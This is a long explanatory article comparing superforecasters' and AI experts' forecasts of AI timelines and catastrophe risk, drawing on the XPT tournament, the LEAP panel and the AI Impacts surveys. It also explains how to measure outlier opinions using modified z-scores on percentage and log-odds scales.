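# Outlier opinions on AI timelines and risk: how to identify and test them

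## The gap between superforecasters and AI experts

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern when AI systems will match people at most kinds of work and how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. A person's answer to the first question is their AI timeline. People who have thought hard about the subject give timelines decades apart, and their probabilities of catastrophe can differ by a factor of a hundred.

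With a range that wide, some opinions will look extreme. An outlier is an opinion far from most of a stated group's opinions on a stated question. It isn't necessarily wrong, and someone can hold it for good reasons. Even a reasonable view can turn out wrong, so showing that a forecast is unusual, unreasonable, or wrong takes different evidence in each case.

Much of what we know about disagreement over AI comes from studies that compare superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record of short-term prediction, while domain experts are people whom a study's organisers recruited for their knowledge of a subject. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, has run two large studies with both groups, a tournament in 2022 and a repeated survey that began in 2025.

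### Who the two groups are

The term "superforecaster" comes from a geopolitical forecasting contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran over several years. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it with thousands of online volunteers. Each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them on teams together for the following year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Most superforecasters qualified this way, but Good Judgment Inc. also adds the best performers from its public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The paper also cites evidence that the original superforecasters stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not produce.

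In an interview for Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said the questions behind that record were about things like who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether protests would break out in a given country. Superforecasters can therefore claim a tested skill at turning scattered evidence into probabilities for events within a year or two. It is less clear whether that skill carries over to AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with FRI, notes that there is little evidence of superforecasters' accuracy on technical subjects, over long periods, or on events unlike those in the record.

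Domain experts know the research, the institutions and the arguments, and they may see a mechanism that an outsider would miss. But nobody has selected them for accuracy, and a field can have its own groupthink, to which Hadshar suggests superforecasters may be less prone. A domain expert on AI also need not do technical AI research. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the participants, so his account is weak evidence about the expert group.

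### Probabilities and medians

One outcome rarely proves a probability forecast right or wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen, so researchers score forecasters over many questions. IARPA's contest used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2(p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it does not. Over many questions, people with more accurate probabilities get better scores.

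Scoring forecasts doesn't work for very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction by 2100 a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%. If humanity dies out, no one will be left to score them. If it survives, their scores will be 0.0018 and about 0.00003, both almost perfect. The difference is far too small to show who judged better, and Alexander observes that the tournament's participants must have realised this.

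To summarise a group, FRI usually reports the median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If nine people say 0% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 9% and the median is still 0%. Researchers like medians for questions that attract a few enormous answers because those answers have little effect on the result. But a median doesn't show how spread out the answers are. A median of 3% could come from a group who all say about 3%, or from a group split between 0.01% and 30% with hardly anyone near the middle.

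When the question is about a date, each forecaster gives their own median, the year by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. The group's figure is the median of those years, so it doesn't show how unsure each forecaster was.

### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock and Karger began planning the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a book with his own estimates of the risks to humanity, which people were citing widely, but nobody had asked a large group of people the same questions in the same words. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. (Hadshar's overview gives the two totals the other way round, but it also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the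 AI questions, which would be impossible if there were only 80.) Only about 30 of the experts were experts on AI, and every "AI expert" figure from the tournament is based on their answers.

These people had volunteered for a lot of work. The recruitment call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 to anyone who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, says participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. Readers who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* cited two more facts about selection from the full report. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is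 common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined an AI catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Every participant answered the questions about these risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and spending.

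The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another round of revisions. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' conclusions. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and the tournament produced more than five million words.

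FRI found it hard to pay for accuracy on questions about 2100, because the answers won't be known for decades. For questions that resolve after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest earned more. FRI also awarded prizes for good written arguments. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but it directly measures how well they predict other forecasters' answers, and no one yet knows how closely that is related to accuracy over decades.

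The final medians, as Hadshar reports them, were these:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Whether the gap is larger for 2030 or 2100 depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is 35 times the superforecasters', but both medians are well under 1%, and the difference is about a third of a percentage point. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median is a little under six times the superforecasters', and the difference is almost ten percentage points.

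In the tournament, experts and superforecasters both put the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%. This is some evidence against the idea that experts are gloomier about everything or handle small probabilities badly. Karger thinks the two groups agree where there is a usable base rate, meaning a record of how often such events have happened before. There is no such base rate for nuclear extinction by 2100, which nuclear experts put at about 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. The gap in percentage points was widest for AI.

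The superforecasters also took the risk from AI seriously. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, nearly twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

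The two groups differed less on timelines. FRI asked when the first advanced AI system would appear, defining such a system by a long list of required abilities. The AI experts' median was 2046, compared with 2060 for the superforecasters. The groups disagreed more about how such systems would affect the world. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

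A follow-up survey by FRI provides a rough test of how much of the gap in risk estimates comes from timelines. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world comparably, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio between the two medians fell from about nine to six, so most of the disagreement, by that measure, remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. However, only 23 AI experts answered, and the wording of the two questions differed somewhat.

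Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument, neither the superforecasters nor the AI experts had materially changed the other group's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Few people changed their minds even among the most active participants. Ideal reasoners who pooled their evidence should have moved closer together. They suggest that people look for confirmation of what they already think when events are unlikely to embarrass them.

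Some participants have a more mundane explanation. In comments on FRI's announcement, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another doubted that a comment thread was suited to the task. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions. These complaints are reasonable, and they make the tournament a poor guide to what a better argument might achieve. Still, the gap remained when FRI later ran a smaller, more concentrated exercise on AI alone. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned side put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%.

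The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions with known outcomes so far, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

### Where the groups stood in 2026

The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT. The main source for more recent opinion is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI launched in June 2025 and plans to continue for at least three years. FRI asks the same people a handful of questions about once a month, so it can track how their views change. It bases part of their pay on accuracy on questions that resolve soon enough to score.

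LEAP's expert group is much larger than the tournament's and has a different makeup. Murphy and colleagues wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated papers at AI conferences, economists, staff of AI companies, and researchers at think tanks. Across the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

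As in 2022, the people who accepted FRI's invitation were not a random sample of those invited. About 28% of the responding experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people on the invitation list, while staff of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues weighted the responses to match the list, and the headline results hardly changed. But weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers recorded. The results could still be skewed if, among economists of the same age and affiliation, those who find AI alarming were more likely to respond.

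In those first waves the experts and superforecasters largely agreed, with the superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. (One question, on slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, has drawn a dispute over whether its answers are probabilities at all, which a commenter raised under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.)

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on some measures. AGI here meant a system on the commercial market that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful desk work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of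 the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them sound earlier than they are. The median expert forecasts are an 80% chance that it does and, if so, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Treating these medians as if they were one person's views gives roughly a 40% overall chance of AGI by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The three-year difference between the groups is also small compared with the spread of the experts' conditional forecast, whose middle half runs from 2039 to 2065.

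The superforecasters also expected a nearer milestone sooner than the experts did. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. FRI asked when a system would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. For the end of 2026, the experts expected 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to both groups' forecasts for the end of the year.

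Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, rated on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Level 8 represents a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' larger increase roughly halved the gap between the groups in nine months.

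The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered risk and used the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) shows that these estimates depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. If AI remained a capable assistant to human workers through 2030, the expert medians were 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the same three dates. If by 2030 it could match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks, the medians were 1%, 5% and 10%. Experts who agree on how dangerous each scenario would be could therefore still report very different overall risks if they expect different speeds of progress.

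The text of FRI's summary gives no superforecaster medians for catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the gap on catastrophe has narrowed as the gap on timelines has. It does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave this a median probability of 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. Someone can consistently think such an event very likely and a catastrophe very unlikely, because the threshold for catastrophe is more than 800 million deaths.

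### Why the two studies do not subtract

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and LEAP's experts put it at 5%. The two groups consist of different people, so the difference doesn't show that expert concern fell by more than half in four years. The tournament's figure comes from about 30 specialists, many of whom had sought out a tournament on existential risk, while LEAP's comes from a panel in which computer scientists get a quarter of the weight and economists, policy staff and industry employees get the rest.

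A group's median forecast can change a lot when its membership changes, even if no individual changes their forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five AI specialists answer 2%, 5%, 12%, 20% and 40%, for a median of 12%. If four economists who answer 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 2% join them, the median of all nine falls to 2%.

It is hard to say how far this happened between the XPT and LEAP. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among their four kinds of expert, and these were rarely statistically significant, which suggests that including economists may matter less than one would guess. But that finding comes from LEAP's first three waves, which covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. It may not hold for catastrophe, where the XPT's groups disagreed most even though their forecasts of AI benchmarks were close. The XPT figures also came at the end of months of discussion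 among participants, whereas LEAP's come from a survey that FRI expects to take an expert 30 to 40 minutes.

The superforecasters' timelines are also hard to compare because the questions differed. Their 2022 forecast of 2060 was for a system that met a long list of capabilities. Their 2026 forecast of 2047 was for agreement among a panel's members, under a different definition, and it assumed that AGI would arrive this century. The superforecasters probably did shorten their timelines, given how their answers changed on the repeated question about AI's effect on society, but the 13-year difference doesn't measure by how much.

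Each study does let us compare people who answered the same question at the same time, but even then the medians leave out much of the variation in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the total variation in their experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement between people. The split was nearly even, 49% to 51%. For instance, when experts forecast the share of new drug revenue in 2040 that will come from AI-discovered drugs, the top quarter expected more than half and the bottom quarter less than a tenth. That disagreement among experts is far larger than the gap between the typical expert and the typical superforecaster on most of LEAP's questions.

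A forecast of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is nearly five times the superforecasters' 2022 median, slightly below the median of the AI experts who argued with them, and twice the 2026 median of LEAP's experts. None of these comparisons yet helps determine whether the forecast is correct. When two groups differ, what would show which group, or which person within either group, is the outlier?

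## What makes an opinion an outlier

*How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) uses an older statistical definition, in which an outlier is an observation that "appears to be inconsistent with the remainder of that set of data". The same observation can therefore be an outlier in one set of data and ordinary in another.

Whether an opinion is an outlier can depend on the view itself, the comparison group, the question and the scale. In the first stage of the XPT, one superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 at 21.9%. The superforecasters' final median was 0.0001%, so that person was very unusual among superforecasters, but would be ordinary among people who expect disaster within the decade. The wording of the question matters as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on risk, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by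 2100 equals the experts' median if the question assumes rapid AI progress, but is five times their median if it assumes slow progress. The worked example below shows the effect of the scale, which is less obvious.

### Minority, dissenting, unreasonable and false views

A minority view is one that fewer than half of a group hold, but it can still have many supporters. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five groups of experts, concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though many experts disagree. Someone who expects AGI by then may well be in the minority without being an outlier.

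Dissent means opposing a position that a group, or its leading members, have taken. Many prominent AI researchers have signed a statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The computer scientist Yann LeCun dissents and considers the probability effectively zero. In percentage points, his estimate is close to the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and six of those superforecasters answered exactly 0%.

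A view is unreasonable if the person holding it has reasoned badly or ignored the evidence. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from any cause. Each number could be close to a group's median, but they are inconsistent because "any cause" includes AI.

A false view can be the most typical view in the group. The XPT's superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, so a participant could match the group's median on those questions and still be wrong. Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate the same problem with 20 invented measurements, four of which come from an instrument with the wrong setting. One of the four is more than twice as large as any other measurement, but the other three look normal. Likewise, a respondent who misreads a survey question may happen to give a typical answer, such as 5%, and the mistake won't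 show up in any measure of distance from the other answers.

Outliers can also be the most informative opinions in a group. For example, a forecaster who has used an unreleased AI system might give a very different forecast from everyone else because the others haven't seen it. An outlier opinion is therefore a reason to ask how the person reached it.

### Three ways to measure distance

The simplest measure is percentile rank, the share of the group whose answers are lower than a given person's. It doesn't depend on the scale, since converting percentages to odds or logarithms leaves the answers in the same order. But it doesn't measure how far an answer is from the others. If the highest answer in a group is 20%, a newcomer who says 21% ranks above everyone in it, and so does one who says 99%. Every group also has a highest and a lowest answer, even when its members nearly agree.

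Unlike percentile rank, distance from the median measures how far an opinion is from the typical answer, but it has to be judged against the spread of the group's answers. A gap of ten percentage points is large if everyone else's answers lie between 1% and 3%, and small if they range from 0% to 90%.

The modified z-score divides the distance by a measure of the group's typical spread:

M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

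Here x is the person's answer and MAD is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between the group members' answers and the group's median. The constant 0.6745 scales the score so that, when data follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, a score of 2 means roughly two standard deviations from the centre.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest investigating scores above 3.5 or below −3.5 as possible outliers. They chose that cut-off after simulating normally distributed data, where it produced false alarms between 5% and 10% of the time. Large surveys need particular care, because a bigger sample will usually contain a more extreme answer by chance alone. In normally distributed data, a single observation has about a 0.1% chance of being at least three standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 100 has a 13% chance.

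The more familiar z-score uses the mean and standard deviation instead of the median and MAD. It works badly here because an extreme answer pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, which makes that answer look less extreme. In a sample of n observations that includes the one being tested, the z-score can't exceed (n − 1)/√n. For ten people the limit is 2.85, so the common rule of flagging scores above 3 can't flag anyone.

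Several extreme answers can also make one another harder to detect, which statisticians call masking. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give a list of ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two large numbers have ordinary z-scores of about 1.9 but modified z-scores of about 26. More elaborate tests can fail in the same way. *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example with 54 numbers. A test for a single outlier finds none at the usual 5% significance level, but a test for up to ten finds three.

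Forecasts of AI risk are especially prone to this problem. For extinction by 2030, the standard deviation of the XPT superforecasters' answers was 2.6 percentage points, about 26,000 times their median. A superforecaster who answered 5% would have been less than two standard deviations from the mean, even though 5% is 50,000 times the median.

The median and the MAD stay reliable until almost half the answers are extreme. But if more than half of a group give the same round number, the MAD is zero and the modified z-score is undefined.

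### Ten people and two scales

Suppose nine people estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%. We compare them with a tenth person, who says 50%.

The median of the nine is 5%. Their distances from it, in order, are 0, 0, 3, 4, 4.5, 4.9, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, so the MAD is 4.5. The tenth person is 45 points above the median and scores 0.6745 × 45 / 4.5, or 6.7, far above the cut-off. The person who said 0.1% is only 4.9 points below the median and scores −0.7.

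The answers can also be converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The median answer of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and the tenth person's 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which are 19 times the median. An answer of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, about 53 times lower than the median. On the log-odds scale, the median is −2.94 and the MAD is 0.95. The person who said 0.1% scores 2.8 and is further out than the tenth person, who scores 2.1, but neither reaches 3.5.

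The table gives scores for some other possible answers, compared with the same nine people. A minus sign means the answer is below the median.

| Answer | Score in percentages | Score in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −0.7 | −4.5 |
| 0.1% | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 14.1 | 5.4 |

In percentages, any answer above about 28% is an outlier, but no low answer can be, because even 0% is only five points from the median. In log-odds, an answer is an outlier if it is below about 0.04% or above about 88%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% for an existential catastrophe from AI would be an outlier from this group on either scale. Whether an answer like 50% or 0.01% is an outlier depends on the scale.

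### Which scale to use

Percentage points are a suitable way to compare risk estimates when deciding what to do. Suppose a programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. That is a reduction of five percentage points for someone who puts the risk at 50%, half a point for someone at the median of 5%, and a hundredth of a point for someone at 0.1%. The person at 50% therefore has a much stronger reason to fund the programme than the median person does, while the benefits expected by the median person and the person at 0.1% differ by less than half a point.

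Log-odds are better for comparing how people read the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, new evidence adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds, and the amount depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 5% to 50% takes evidence that is 19 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Moving from 5% to 0.1% takes evidence about 53 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The person at 0.1% therefore claims stronger evidence for departing from the median than the person at 50% does.

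Log-odds have the drawback of magnifying differences between tiny probabilities, which people may have chosen carelessly. Someone who types 0.001% might just as easily have typed 0.01%, and an answer of exactly 0% is infinitely far from any nonzero answer. Taken literally, 0% also means that no evidence could change the person's mind, although some respondents probably mean only that the risk is too small to bother with.

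Whether a value is an outlier can depend on the scale used. Iglewicz and Hoaglin discuss the blood lead levels of 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery plant. The highest level, 73 micrograms per decilitre, is an outlier under a common rule with a cut-off of 66, but not after they take logarithms. They warn that an artful choice of scale can make real outliers disappear, and they prefer scales that make sense for the subject. With forecasts of AI risk, a critic could use percentages to make a high estimate look eccentric, or log-odds to do the same to a low one. It is safer to choose the scale before seeing whose opinion it singles out, or to report results on both scales.

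### Split groups and people who answer "never"

All three measures assume that a group has a centre. Suppose five people answer 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%, and another five answer 30%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 60%. The median is 16%, which nobody answered. A newcomer who says 16% gets a modified z-score of zero, as if that were the most typical view, even though the nearest answer is 14 percentage points away. The median is also unstable. It falls to 2% if the person who said 60% leaves, and rises to 30% if the person who said 0.5% leaves instead.

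When opinions split into two clusters, it makes more sense to describe both and measure how far a person is from the nearer one. NIST recommends plotting the data alongside any formal test, and a plot would show the split. Examining the clusters can also be useful for finding out, for example, that two sets of respondents understood the question differently.

Some people think that AGI will never arrive, and leaving them out can change which timelines count as outliers. Suppose nine people answer 2030, 2033, 2035, 2040, 2045, 2060, 2080, never and never. If "never" counts as later than any date, the median is 2045 and the MAD is 15 years. The 2080 forecast then scores 1.6, which is unremarkable. If a researcher drops the two people who gave no date, the median moves to 2040, the MAD falls to seven years, and the 2080 forecast scores 3.9, which makes it an outlier.

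Keeping the "never" answers in the calculation doesn't fully solve the problem. "Never" is infinitely far from any finite median, so as long as the median and the MAD are finite, it counts as an outlier no matter how many people say it. Engineers have a similar problem when they test how long parts last and some are still working when the test ends. They know only that the true lifetime of those parts is longer than the recorded one. Iglewicz and Hoaglin could offer no definite rules for finding outliers in such data.

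A two-part question avoids much of this because it lets us compare people on each part. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked whether AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, when. Someone might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving this century but expect it around 2050 if it does. Their probability is far below the experts' median of 80%, but their date matches the experts' median. Asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed year also works, since people who think it will never arrive can answer with a probability at or near zero.

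### Why a gap between two groups has no outlier

The XPT's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 about ten percentage points higher than the superforecasters did. This gap alone gives no reason to treat one group as the outlier rather than the other. Anyone who uses it to call the experts alarmist, or the superforecasters complacent, has already taken one group as the standard.

The modified z-score can differ depending on which group serves as the comparison, but this difference doesn't show which group is better informed. Suppose the members of group A answer 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%, and those of group B answer 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%. In log-odds, B's median scores 4.8 when compared with A, while A's median scores only 1.1 when compared with B. B's typical member is therefore an outlier in A, but A's typical member is not an outlier in B. The scores differ only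 because A's members agree more closely with one another, which might be because they have excellent evidence or because they all read the same things.

A third group can help in a limited sense, by showing which of the two views is closer to other people's, but the result depends on which third group is used. Leaving aside the four years between the studies, the LEAP experts' median of 5% is clearly closer to the superforecasters' 2.13% than to the AI experts' 12% in percentage points, but almost exactly halfway between them in log-odds. Thirteen forecasters from the group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe of certain kinds. That is a different question, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, but a comparison with that group would make the superforecasters look unusual rather than the AI experts. A third group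 is also much less useful if its members took their views from one of the first two.

To judge which group is more accurate, rather than which is larger, we need a standard independent of all of them. The obvious one is how well each group has predicted events, but they were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions, so their records don't settle the matter. It would also have been some evidence if one side had persuaded the other, but neither did.

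### Differences within groups are larger

Individual forecasts of extinction risk from AI vary far more than the group medians do, though comparing medians can give the impression of two camps, each with its own view. The XPT collected 163 forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Leaving out the seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the 95th percentile was 37%, nearly 400,000 times as high. The medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts, 0.38% and 3%, differ by a factor of eight. In log-odds, the gap between the medians is about a sixth of the distance between those two percentiles.

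The very low answers account for most of that range when it is measured as a ratio. The overall median was about 1%, so the 95th percentile was 37 times the median, while the 5th percentile was about one ten-thousandth of it. Some of the spread among the low answers is probably noise, because few people have practice telling a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-100,000 risk. But in percentage points, the high estimates make up nearly all of the range, because half of the answers fall between 0% and 1%. On either scale, we can infer little about a person's opinion from the group they belong to.

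Groups can also have clearly different medians and still overlap heavily. In LEAP's first waves, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. Murphy and colleagues also compared individuals across the questions about AI progress. Their figures imply that a randomly chosen expert would expect faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public in roughly 58 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance alone.

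One person's uncertainty can be as wide as the disagreement between people. On the question about work hours, a quarter of the experts gave a central forecast of 9% or less and a quarter gave 30% or more. The median expert's own range was almost the same, with a one-in-four chance that the figure would be below 9% and a one-in-four chance that it would be above 28%. The median expert's central forecast was 18%, but they also saw nearly a one-in-four chance that the figure would be 30% or more, so an expert whose central forecast is 30% may not disagree with them sharply.

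Disagreement between experts accounted for 35% of the total variation in forecasts of work hours for 2025 and 47% for 2030. The experts' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for the rest.

Even people known for bold forecasts can be very uncertain about timing. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for the arrival of artificial superintelligence, with a 10% chance that it arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. Two people whose central estimates are decades apart can therefore still agree that either date is quite possible.

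Forecasts of catastrophe don't allow the same comparison. Someone who gives a 5% chance has already included all their uncertainty about the event in that number. A survey that collects only the number can't show whether they would defend it or move to 20% after an hour's conversation.

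## Whether surveys measure what AI researchers believe

To judge whether a view is unusual among AI researchers, one has to know something about what they think, and most of that knowledge comes from surveys. An AI researcher here means someone who does technical research on AI. Survey organisers usually find these people through their publications, then decide whom to invite, how to word the questions and how to combine the answers. Each decision can change the published median, and therefore whose opinion looks extreme.

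The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known of these surveys in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Over the previous fourteen months, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving had moved 13 years earlier, so the 2023 figures are not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think at the end of 2026. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its lead researcher, Katja Grace, still described those results as "coming soon" in the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The 2023 survey remains useful for studying how surveys work, because AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question.

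### From a population to a published median

No complete list of AI researchers exists, so survey organisers need a sampling frame, which is a list of people they can contact. AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. This frame leaves out people who build AI systems at companies without publishing. It also gives a student who co-wrote one paper the same weight as the head of a laboratory. For its previous survey, in 2022, AI Impacts had used only two of the six venues, so the change in the frame could have explained some of the change in the forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

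AI Impacts first offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded so much more often that AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. If people who respond think differently from people who don't, the results have non-response bias, which sending more invitations doesn't fix.

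Wording can introduce error even if everyone responds. Two versions of what looks like the same question may make respondents think of different events, and some respondents have no opinion until they are asked for one. The results also depend on how the organisers combine the answers, because a mean, a median and an averaged curve can differ considerably.

Having more respondents reduces only the error due to chance in who answers. With thousands of answers, that error is small, so the confidence intervals around the 2023 forecasts are narrow. These intervals don't account for errors from the sampling frame, non-response or question wording, and their narrowness doesn't mean that researchers agree.

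### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defining it as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone replaced the workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance by 2116.

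An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI. But researchers predicted that it would become feasible 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, people had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date.

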